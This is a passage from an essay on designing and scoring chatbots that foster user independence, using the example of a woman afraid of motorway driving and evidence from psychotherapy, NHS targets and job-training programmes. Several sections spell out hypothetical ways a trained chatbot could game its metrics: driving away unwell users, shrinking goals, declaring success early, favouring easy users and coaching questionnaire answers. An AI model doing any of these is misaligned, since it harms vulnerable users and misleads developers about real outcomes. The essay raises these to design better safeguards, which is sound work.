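This approach works for a crisis because a reply can be clearly good or bad at the time it is given. It works less well for independence because a simulated Ruth doesn't practise motorway driving between conversations. Her skills grow only if the programmer writes a rule that makes them grow. The chatbot would learn to withhold reassurance if the rule is that reassurance makes clients more dependent, and to offer it if the rule is that reassurance gives them the courage to try. Researchers would need follow-up data from real users to know which rule to write.

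## How could a model meet such a target without helping anyone?

The easiest way to measure whether someone still needs a chatbot is to count their conversations, because the developer already has the data. But a model can easily lower that count without helping anyone, since people stop using things that don't work.

### Left or stayed, well or unwell

Three months after Ruth first writes to a chatbot about motorways, she may have left or stayed, and she may be well or unwell. Suppose a developer gives 1,000 new users version B, which asks people to try the drive first, and another 1,000 a version C, which is curt and vague. A researcher then contacts all 2,000 people and gets these invented results:

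| Three months later | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Left and well | 500 | 200 |
| Left and unwell | 200 | 500 |
| Stayed and well | 200 | 100 |
| Stayed and unwell | 100 | 200 |
| **Still using it** | 300 | 300 |
| **Well, whether or not they left** | 700 | 300 |

The developer's own records contain only the "still using it" row. Versions B and C each lost 700 users, so a reward for falling use would score them equally, even though 71 percent of the people who left B were well and only 29 percent of those who left C were. If C became a little more unpleasant and drove away another 100 unwell users, it would score higher than B.

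Continued use is also ambiguous. Some of the 200 well people who still use B may only be asking it for recipes, while the 100 unwell ones may need more help, from the chatbot or from someone else.

### How many people leave before they are better?

Swift and Greenberg's *Premature discontinuation in adult psychotherapy* (2012) pooled 669 studies of people leaving therapy early. *A treatment by disorder meta analysis of dropout from psychotherapy* gives the overall dropout rate in these studies as 19.7 percent of almost 84,000 adult clients. An earlier review of 125 studies had found a rate of 47 percent.

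The answer depends heavily on what counts as dropping out. Xiao et al. (2023) point out that Swift and Greenberg's dropout rate was about 18 percent when dropping out meant failing to complete a study's protocol, and 37 percent when therapists judged who had dropped out. A general chatbot has no protocol for users to complete and no therapist to judge whether they dropped out.

People abandon apps much faster. The median therapeutic app keeps only 4 percent of its users after 15 days. A developer who counted every departure as a recovery could report a 96 percent recovery rate by then.

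Even a service that measures symptoms at every session can't explain most of its departures. According to NHS England (2026), 160,175 referrals to NHS Talking Therapies ended in June 2026. Of these, 58,029 had finished a course of treatment and 26,698 (one in six of all endings) had reliably recovered.

Not all of the other five in six were failures. In *Does the NHS Talking Therapies service have an attrition problem?*, Bagri (2024) broke down how referrals ended in 2023/24. The service never assessed 16 percent of referrals, 11 percent declined treatment, and 20 percent were unsuitable or ended by mutual agreement. Another 23 percent did not complete treatment, and Bagri wants the service to record more about why.

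The official figure of 37 percent for finished courses includes some people who left early, because anyone who attended two sessions counts as having finished. Therapists and other staff recorded only 25 percent of referrals as complete, though Bagri thinks this figure is too low.

### Shortcuts that training could find

Training favours whatever scores well, so a chatbot can do any of this without intending to. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* makes the same point about clinics, where staff may learn to do it by trial and improvement without noticing.

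If the target is less use, the chatbot could meet it by giving Ruth generic advice, taking a long time to get to the point, or sending her to a helpline whenever she sounds upset. The limit on dependence that Wang and colleagues propose has the same weakness, since a user who has given up on the chatbot doesn't turn to it in her bad moments.

If the target is goals achieved, the chatbot can meet it by making the goals easier. Ruth says she wants to drive to work, and the chatbot suggests sitting in the parked car for five minutes. It then records this first step as the goal and congratulates her on finishing. The shortcut is hard to spot because the first step is sensible. Setting the levels lower on her goal scale would also raise her score without her driving any more.

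A reward for finishing quickly would favour declaring success early. After one good week, the chatbot tells Ruth how far she has come and asks whether she feels ready to stop. She says yes, but she has just been praised and is in a good mood, so her agreement is weak evidence that the improvement will last.

A target for the share of users who recover makes it profitable to concentrate on people who are likely to recover anyway. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* used records of 7,064 patients from one English service to show how much this depends on the definition of success:

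| Depression at the start | Below both clinical thresholds at the end | Large enough fall in both depression and anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Severe | 22.9% | 40.6% |

Someone with mild depression needs only a small improvement to get below the threshold, but their score has little room to fall. So the first definition favours treating mild cases and the second favours treating severe ones.

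A chatbot open to everyone can't turn people away at intake, but it could be patient with users who are easy to help and tedious with the rest. If the developer scored only people who had at least two conversations, many of the rest would leave before they were included. This could also move help from poorer people to richer ones. Nuffield Trust's *NHS Talking Therapies (IAPT) programme* reports that in 2022/23, 55 percent of patients from the least deprived tenth of areas recovered, compared with 42 percent from the most deprived tenth.

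Finally, a chatbot that gives users a questionnaire could influence their answers. It might remind Ruth of everything that went well that week just before asking about her mood, or suggest that she try the questions again when she has calmed down. Her score would improve without any change in how she lives.

### How job-training centres timed their exits

American job-training centres found several of these shortcuts decades ago. From 1982, a federal programme let more than 620 local centres decide whom to train and how, and the Department of Labor judged them by results. According to *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003), the most important measure was the share of people who had a job on the day the centre closed their case, a step the programme also called termination. Centres that met their target got somewhat larger budgets.

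Under an earlier programme, centres could close a case whenever they liked, and some kept unemployed people's cases open for two or three years after last seeing them. The department therefore made centres close a case once someone had gone 90 days without training.

Centres then learned to time case closures within the 90 days. If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, they typically closed the case at once. Otherwise, they waited until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke found that reporting employment on the day training ended would have lowered centres' employment rates by 20 percent on average.

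Centres' decisions about when to close cases depended partly on their own scores. At the end of the financial year, centres far above or far below their target were quicker to close the cases of unemployed people, because these failures would not change that year's award. A centre just above its target had a reason to delay these closures until the next year. Waiting could have given people time to find work, but it is hard to see how timing closures around a centre's score helped anyone find a job.

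The centres that timed exits most carefully also raised people's earnings the least. Courty and Marschke think that tracking exit dates took staff time away from training. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) concludes that timing exits harmed the programme's real goal. Poor training may also have led some centres to rely more on timing, which would explain part of the link.

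In 1990 the department began measuring jobs and earnings three months after the exit instead. Courty and Marschke later surveyed centre managers, and nine of the eleven who answered this question said staff now kept track of people until the follow-up date. Some centres paid for childcare or transport, or pressed employers to keep someone on until the third month. Another phoned people in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and then stopped contacting them.

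Some of this help was probably useful, since a parent can't keep a job without childcare. But the new measure may mainly have shifted the centres' attention to a date three months later. Courty and Marschke trace much of the problem to the fact that job training has no natural beginning or end, so someone has to choose when to measure. Most chatbot conversations have no natural end either, and a chatbot that influences when an episode closes also influences when it gets scored.

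Paying by results can also change whom a service helps. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch job-placement firms as their contracts moved from partial to full payment by results. The firms selected easier clients, though this had little effect on the programme's outcomes. Full payment seems to have got more of the readily employable clients into jobs, but those jobs didn't last any longer.

### Recovery targets in NHS Talking Therapies

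For years, England's therapy programme had a target for half of eligible patients to recover. In 2019 Elizabeth Cotton, a psychotherapist and researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, surveyed 650 of the programme's staff. *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims* (Dalton, 2021) reports that 41 percent of them said they had been asked to manipulate data about patients' progress.

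According to the British Sociological Association (2021), Cotton said that managers had encouraged therapists to coach patients on questionnaires about the service and to repeat them until the answers were positive. When patients left without telling anyone, managers encouraged therapists to fill in the forms for them. One therapist described being told not to upload questionnaires that showed an anxiety disorder the regular data missed, so that the service could discharge the patient as recovered. The therapist said that people often came back within weeks.

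Claire Murdoch, the NHS's national mental health director, replied that patients give their views on the service outside their sessions, without the therapist present. She said that therapists with concerns about the data should report them to their professional body. Her reply makes it less plausible that therapists coached patients, but it doesn't address the claim that they filled in forms for people who had left. The survey counted staff who had been asked to manipulate data, not those who did, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

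The recovery rate leaves out people who attended fewer than two sessions, but it includes those who dropped out after two. Critics quoted in PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* are therefore partly right that the rate looks better than it should because it leaves out people who drop out. NHS England also counts patients with no final score as not recovered, so services can't hide failures by not recording final scores.

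The lack of follow-up is a more serious gap. Services don't have to check on patients after treatment, and several have confirmed that they don't do so. Paul Atkinson, a psychotherapist, suspects the results would be awful after six months, but admits that nobody knows. An NHS spokesperson responded to the criticism by pointing to the programme's routine collection of outcomes, which stops when treatment ends.

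The national recovery rate has stayed close to 50 percent. It was 50.2 percent in 2021/22 (PoliticsHome) and 49.9 percent the following year (Nuffield Trust). NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) reports 50.5 percent for 2024-25 and 50.1 percent for 2025-26. Services that managed their figures to meet the target could produce this pattern, but so could a treatment that works about equally well every year.

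Any pressure may come more from the targets themselves than from money. In NHS England's (2018) case study of Birmingham, only 5 percent of a service's payment depended on quality and outcomes.

Since April 2024, the national standards have used reliable recovery and reliable improvement, so a one-point fall across the threshold no longer helps a service to meet them. The programme's manual warns services against shifting towards milder cases, and against adding a single workshop after an assessment so that the patient technically counts as having had a course of treatment. The warnings are not evidence that services do these things, but they show that NHS England expects targets to tempt services.

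### Does paying for more treatment make it longer?

Helpers who earn more from longer treatment have the opposite temptation. In the Netherlands, fees for mental health care rose in steps with total treatment time. Douven, Remmerswaal and Zoutenbier (2016), in *Do extrinsically motivated mental health care providers have better treatment outcomes?*, note that passing the next step could be worth many hundreds of euros.

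Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca (2015), in *Unintended effects of reimbursement schedules in mental health care*, analysed national records from 2008 to 2010. Between payment steps, where extra time brought no extra money, treatments were 2 to 7 percent shorter than in a comparison group. Near a step, providers carried on for longer, stretching about 11 to 13 percent of treatments past the next step and raising costs by roughly 7 to 9 percent.

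This is good evidence that payment affects the length of treatment, although the fees depended on total time rather than on each session. *Distribution of monetary incentives in health insurance scheme influences acupuncture treatment choices* tested payment per treatment more directly, in an experiment with 50 doctors of Korean medicine. Two groups prescribed similar amounts until the researchers introduced payments, after which doctors paid per treatment prescribed more than doctors paid per patient.

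But providers don't always lengthen treatment to earn more. In 2012 the number of Dutch mental health patients fell by 20 percent. *Payment schemes and treatment responses after a demand shock* (Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet, 2021) found that self-employed providers on stepped fees didn't make up the lost income by treating their remaining patients for longer. Large institutions on fixed budgets did lengthen treatment, by 8 percent, perhaps because they had been rationing care. An earlier version of the study, *Treatment responses of mental health care providers after a demand shock* (Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet, 2019), found signs that the longer treatments didn't improve outcomes.

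So help can expand to fill the time available even when nobody earns more from it, and a chatbot always has time. Without a reward for long conversations, the chatbot would have one less reason to keep Ruth talking, but it still wouldn't have a reason to stop.

### What would make the shortcuts harder?

The most obvious remedy is to score people some months after the help has stopped. *Paying for prevention in clinical practice* describes a physician to the royal court of Siam, around 1900, who earned a fixed fee for every day the royal family was well, so he gained nothing from extra visits. With follow-up scoring, version C would get credit for 300 people and version B for 700, and ending the help too early would no longer raise the score if the user relapsed before the follow-up.

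If the chatbot could predict the follow-up date, though, training might favour a burst of help the week before, like the one the job centres provided. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring on a random date within a long window, so that centres would spread their efforts evenly. That would probably be good for people trying to keep a job, but with a chatbot it could bring back the problem the target was meant to solve, because the surest way to have Ruth calm on a random date is to calm her every day. The follow-up would also need to record how much help she had that week, from this chatbot or any other.

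Counting people who don't answer as unwell, as NHS England does with missing final scores, would stop a chatbot from benefiting when dissatisfied users drop out. But it would also reward the chatbot for pestering people until they replied.

Follow-up scores alone can't show who would have recovered anyway. The Siamese royal family, for example, might have stayed well without a physician. The same problem arises with job trainees, whose earnings tend to dip just before they enrol and would often have risen again without training. The American programme's later before-and-after measure of earnings could give centres credit for that rise.

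A comparison group solves this. If 700 of B's 1,000 users are well after six months, but so are 600 of 1,000 similar people randomly assigned to wait, B helped about 100 people. Choosing easy users no longer makes B look better, because both groups contain the same mix. But the developer would have to count everyone it assigned, including people who left after one message.

Such experiments can be slow and expensive. An experiment at just 16 of the job-training centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. A software company could run a trial for far less, but it couldn't stop people in the comparison group from using a rival's chatbot.

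A cheaper way to discourage cherry-picking is to give more credit for helping people who are harder to help. In *Curbing Creamskimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke found that caseworkers enrolled more people from a group when the rewards for serving it rose, including some who did less well. Caseworkers could still pick the most promising people within each group. A chatbot that earned extra credit for helping severely depressed users might likewise favour those with supportive families.

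Developers could also keep some measures out of training. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose checking how closely a measure tracks the real goal before and after an organisation starts rewarding it. If the correlation falls, someone is probably gaming the measure. Suppose users' reports of practising alone correlate at 0.5 with being well a year later, and that correlation drops to 0.2 once a developer trains a chatbot on those reports. The chatbot has probably become better at getting people to report practice than at getting them to practise.

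This test needs a measure of the real goal that training hasn't affected. Each time the developer uses the hidden measure to choose between versions, it acts as a kind of reward, because the versions that happen to score well are kept. Hiding a questionnaire also doesn't help much if the chatbot has taught people to say they're fine whenever anyone asks. A record of whether Ruth drove to work would be harder to distort, though more intrusive to collect.

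Setting a limit on use, instead of rewarding reductions, removes the incentive to keep reducing it. For example, once Ruth brought fewer than half of her bad moments to the chatbot, the chatbot would gain nothing by becoming colder. This is true only of a strict cutoff, not of Wang and colleagues' penalty, which keeps rewarding further reductions.

Version C is useless, so its users may rely on it very little, and it could meet even a strict limit. The developer would need a second limit, such as requiring at least as many people to be well at follow-up as with the previous version. The chatbot might also end up just inside a limit, much as Dutch treatments bunched just past a step in the fees.

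The target also has to allow for people coming back, which the experts surveyed by Greenberg and colleagues include among the things to discuss at a successful ending. Counting a return as a failure would train a chatbot to make Ruth feel she shouldn't need it again, while counting it as a success would favour the hooks and pleas that some companion apps already use when people say goodbye. It seems better to leave returns unscored and measure how she is doing on the follow-up date, whether or not she has been back.

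A rule that ignores returns until the follow-up would make it harder to notice when help had ended too early. Some of the patients in Cotton's survey came back within weeks because their services had discharged them too soon. A developer could have people review early returns without rewarding or penalising the model for how many there are. The reviewers would still have to decide whether Ruth, who came back after a month because a lorry nearly hit her, had stopped too soon or was just following her relapse plan.

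## When is it wrong to aim for the user to leave?

Ruth also asks her chatbot for recipes and help with her tax return, and it wouldn't be a failure if she did so for the rest of her life. A graduation goal suits her fear of motorways because she wants to get over it, and driving alone would show that she had. If a developer applied the same goal to every request, some users would lose help they have good reason to keep.

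### Work that people just want done

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its chatbot. It states that the vast majority of Claude's interactions involve everyday tasks such as coding, writing and analysis, but gives no figures. A restaurant owner who asks for the code for a booking page wants the page, and she would be right to be annoyed if the chatbot tried to teach her programming first. If the chatbot closed down, she could hire a programmer.

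A chatbot should aim for independence only in things the user wants to be able to do herself. That isn't always clear from the request, since a student might ask for the same code as the restaurant owner. In the fractions experiments, people who had mostly asked the AI for answers later did worse alone than people who had asked for hints. So if a user seems to be trying to learn, the chatbot could ask her once whether she wants answers or hints.

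Ruth can have an accountant fill in her tax return, but she has to manage her own fear when a lorry pulls out.

### People who will go on needing help

Victor, who has schizophrenia, might use a chatbot to plan his day and keep track of his clinic appointments. This is more like wearing glasses than having a course of treatment. Training the chatbot to reduce his use would take away support that works. When support stopped in the Madison programme, patients lost much of what they had gained.

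But lasting help can include goals that end. Victor could learn to phone the clinic himself and then move on to another goal, while the chatbot still reminds him of the date. He could also come to rely on several people instead of one helper, which is the aim of Critical Time Intervention. The developer would judge the chatbot by whether he keeps his flat and stays out of hospital, and wouldn't count his continued use against it.

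His needs may also change. If a developer classed him as a permanent user and never revisited that decision, he might keep getting help with things he could now do himself. A review every few months would catch this without making him leave.

### People with nobody else to turn to

A therapist who ends treatment can usually suggest another provider, but some chatbot users have no realistic alternative. Kelly and colleagues warn that a sudden closure could do the most harm in rural and low-resource communities, where clinicians are scarce.

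Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Most were not shut out of care, since 71.3 percent were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. They gave these reasons, among others, for turning to AI instead of a person:

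| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Worry about being judged or misunderstood | 53.0% |
| Professional help was too expensive | 30.7% |
| Professional help wasn't available soon enough | 29.2% |
| The problem didn't seem serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
| Fear of what might happen after telling a professional | 21.3% |

The survey listed more reasons to do with relationships than with access to care, which may have made the relationship reasons look more important. It also recruited people through a survey website, so it can't show how common these reasons are among chatbot users in general. But it suggests that many people who could talk to someone else feel that the consequences would be too serious. One participant feared being admitted to hospital because nobody would be there to watch a husband with Alzheimer's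 disease, a problem that advice to see a professional doesn't solve.

About 33 participants (16.3 percent) used AI as their only support. Some 70 percent of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 51.5 percent of the whole sample. If a chatbot encouraged these people to leave, they might end up with no help.

A developer can respond by having the chatbot help a user find other support first and reduce its own role later, if at all. Suggesting a friend, relative or peer may help. In the survey, participants whose chatbots had done this had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting anyone. But suggesting a friend may not have caused the contact, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned one.

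Varadarajan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how much it would inconvenience them. Someone who takes every worry to a chatbot has fewer chances to find out that her sister wouldn't have minded helping. The experiments didn't involve people in a mental health crisis, and some families are unsafe to confide in. Still, the findings are a reason to help a user write one small request to a person she considers safe.

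Some of the people who would find a chatbot hardest to replace may also be the ones it is most likely to harm, so we shouldn't conclude that people with no one else are best left alone with it. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as the others but more reliance and more harm. Of the 21 who had been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 19 said a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 54 percent of the whole sample. These findings rely on people's memories of their conversations and can't show whether the chatbots made anyone more unwell.

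### Who decides that a user has had enough?

A therapist can end treatment without the client's permission, but has met the client many times and is accountable for the decision. The therapist may also have a waiting list. A chatbot can keep helping Ruth without taking an appointment from anyone else, so the main reason left for turning her away is her own good, which adults normally judge for themselves.

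A chatbot also can't easily judge whether Ruth is ready to leave, since it may hear from her only on her worst mornings. Its mistakes would affect far more people than a therapist's. If a model with a million users wrongly sent away one in ten, 100,000 people would lose help they needed.

The best answer to this objection is that no way of training a chatbot is neutral. Training on users' ratings already pushes it towards version A, which calms Ruth every morning, and nobody asked her about that either. This justifies training a chatbot to support independence, but not to force it on anyone.

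Ruth could instead make the decision when she is calm and be free to change it. Suppose she asks the chatbot in January to withhold reassurance from March onwards, but in March, sitting in the car, she asks for it anyway. The chatbot could remind her of the plan, since making one would otherwise have been pointless, and suggest driving one junction first. If she still wants reassurance after that, the chatbot could give it rather than hold her to a plan she may have good reason to drop.

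### The case for continued access

Kelly and colleagues argue that continuing an AI intervention may be better than even the best-designed ending. In their scenario, a client finishes therapy or comes less often but keeps using the chatbot, and the therapist gets a message if the client shows signs of relapse. The therapist and client, not the AI, decide whether the client will keep using it, and they start discussing this early in treatment. The chatbot would also need thorough testing beforehand and periodic human checks.

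The risk of relapse is the strongest reason to keep a chatbot after therapy. Depression often returns, and a chatbot Daniel already uses might notice a bad month before he would think of booking an appointment. But Kelly and colleagues, who argue for this, have no data comparing people who kept a chatbot after therapy with people who didn't.

The messages to the therapist could also backfire. About a fifth of the people in the survey had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. If Daniel shared that fear, he might hide his symptoms from the chatbot too. He should at least know exactly what would trigger a message, and be able to switch the messages off.

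Someone also has to pay for continued access, and Kelly and colleagues suggest subscriptions or health insurance. A company that charges by the month would then have a reason to see every user as needing lasting support. This is another reason to leave the decision to the therapist and client, although many people who use a general chatbot have no therapist.

Some users would prefer a chatbot that gradually withdraws. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 young adults in the United States, aged 18 to 25, with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety and depression. Each participant chose two of four situations and described what a chatbot should do. Those who chose learning to handle difficult emotions wanted the chatbot to notice their progress and help less. One compared this to taking the training wheels off a bicycle. Most wanted the change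 to be gradual, but one thought the AI should perhaps stop responding when asked the same question repeatedly.

The researchers partly prompted these wishes by describing the help in that situation as meant to make users "need it less over time". The participants were also imagining a chatbot rather than using one that had started to hold back. But their answers show that at least some people find the idea attractive when they think about it calmly.

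The two positions are easier to combine than they seem, because a chatbot can stay available to Ruth for years while doing less of the work each time she comes back. The participant who wanted the chatbot to stop responding is harder to accommodate, because a familiar symptom can have a new cause. She could choose that setting for one worry, but making it the default for everyone would be dangerous.

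### What standards have developers published?

The test for reliance in Anthropic's constitution is whether the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". By that test, the restaurant owner can rely on Claude for her code. The answer changes if a user has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. When a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide that support while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support. So Claude is meant to take an interest in the rest of her life, but not to aim for her to leave.

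Askell and colleagues also warn against paternalism and moralising. They worry that training Claude always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person. The survey gives their concern some support, since it found no detectable link between suggesting professional help and people getting it.

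Version A would probably fail the constitution's test, because Ruth would be unlikely to approve if she looked back on 300 mornings of reassurance and still couldn't drive alone. But the chatbot has to guess what she would think, and its guess may only reflect what its developer hopes she would think. Reliance might also change what people endorse. If Ruth had come to find her sister's encouragement clumsy next to the chatbot's, she might sincerely say she was happy to depend on the chatbot. It would help to ask her on a good day, with her first and latest scores in front of her.

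OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on.

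This definition of agency favours version B, which asks Ruth to try the drive first. But OpenAI calls another of the five values, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach. If Ruth types "Just calm me down", her immediate request favours version A. The new guidance on context may help, because it covers how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. Ruth's plan from January is also evidence of her intent.

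An earlier explanation, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own, and gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as the reasons. The passage is about the good of society, but a model that overruled Ruth for her own good would raise a similar worry.

Both companies leave the difficult cases to the model's judgment. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Whether to reassure Ruth for the 300th time is a hard case. The constitution's test is more useful here because it addresses the reliance itself, though OpenAI's definition of agency describes more clearly what good help should do for her.

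### Which uses should have an exit?

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions and grouped emotional uses of chatbots under three needs: companionship, coping, and reflection on moral, existential or spiritual questions. The goal of having users manage alone fits coping best, since someone wondering whether she still believes in God, for example, isn't learning a skill she can master.

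In the table below, an open door means that regular help stops but the user can return.

| Use | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for one event, such as telling a parent about an illness | Ending | Once she has told them, there is nothing left to prepare |
| Checking the same worry repeatedly | Ending for that question, within a clinician's rules | Each reassuring answer can lead to another check |
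| Learning to cope with a fear | Taper | The user has to practise alone while help is still there |
| Staying well after depression | Open door | Relapse is common, but most weeks need no help |
| Code, recipes and tax forms | No exit goal | The user wants the result and not the skill |
| Living with a lasting illness or disability | No exit goal, but regular reviews | The need continues, though it may change |
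| Thinking about faith or meaning | No exit goal | There is no problem to solve |
| Emotional support for someone with nobody else | No exit goal until other support is in place | Leaving could mean having no help |

Reducing help gradually suits Ruth's driving better than ending it suddenly, because relying on a helper at first can give people the courage to try. Once she drives to work by herself, she gets help only when she asks for it. If another problem comes up years later, she can start again, as in intermittent therapy.

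Companionship is the hardest case to judge. Nobody expects a friendship to have a planned ending, and someone with a full life who enjoys talking to a companion in the evening doesn't need an exit goal. Another user may have stopped seeing her friends since she downloaded the app, and may want to stay because she now has no one else. A developer can make leaving easy for both users and have the companion occasionally ask about the other people in their lives. Going further would mean deciding for adults which relationships are good for them.

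The categories apply to uses, not to people. Ruth might gradually ask for less help with driving while asking for more recipes than ever, so a count of all her messages would hide her progress. A conversation can also change category halfway through. The constitution gives the example of a user whose boss will fire them if they don't get some code fixed. Helping with the code needs no exit goal, but if the user starts writing every night about the fear of losing the job, the chatbot should ask what kind of help they want.

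Sometimes the chatbot won't know which category applies, and some mistakes are much worse than others. If it tries to teach a user who only wants a recipe, the user is annoyed. If it simply reassures Ruth every morning when she asks, she may go years without learning to drive alone. If it withdraws from someone who is suicidal and has nobody else, that person could die. So when it can't tell, it should keep helping and ask the user what they want to be able to do without its help.
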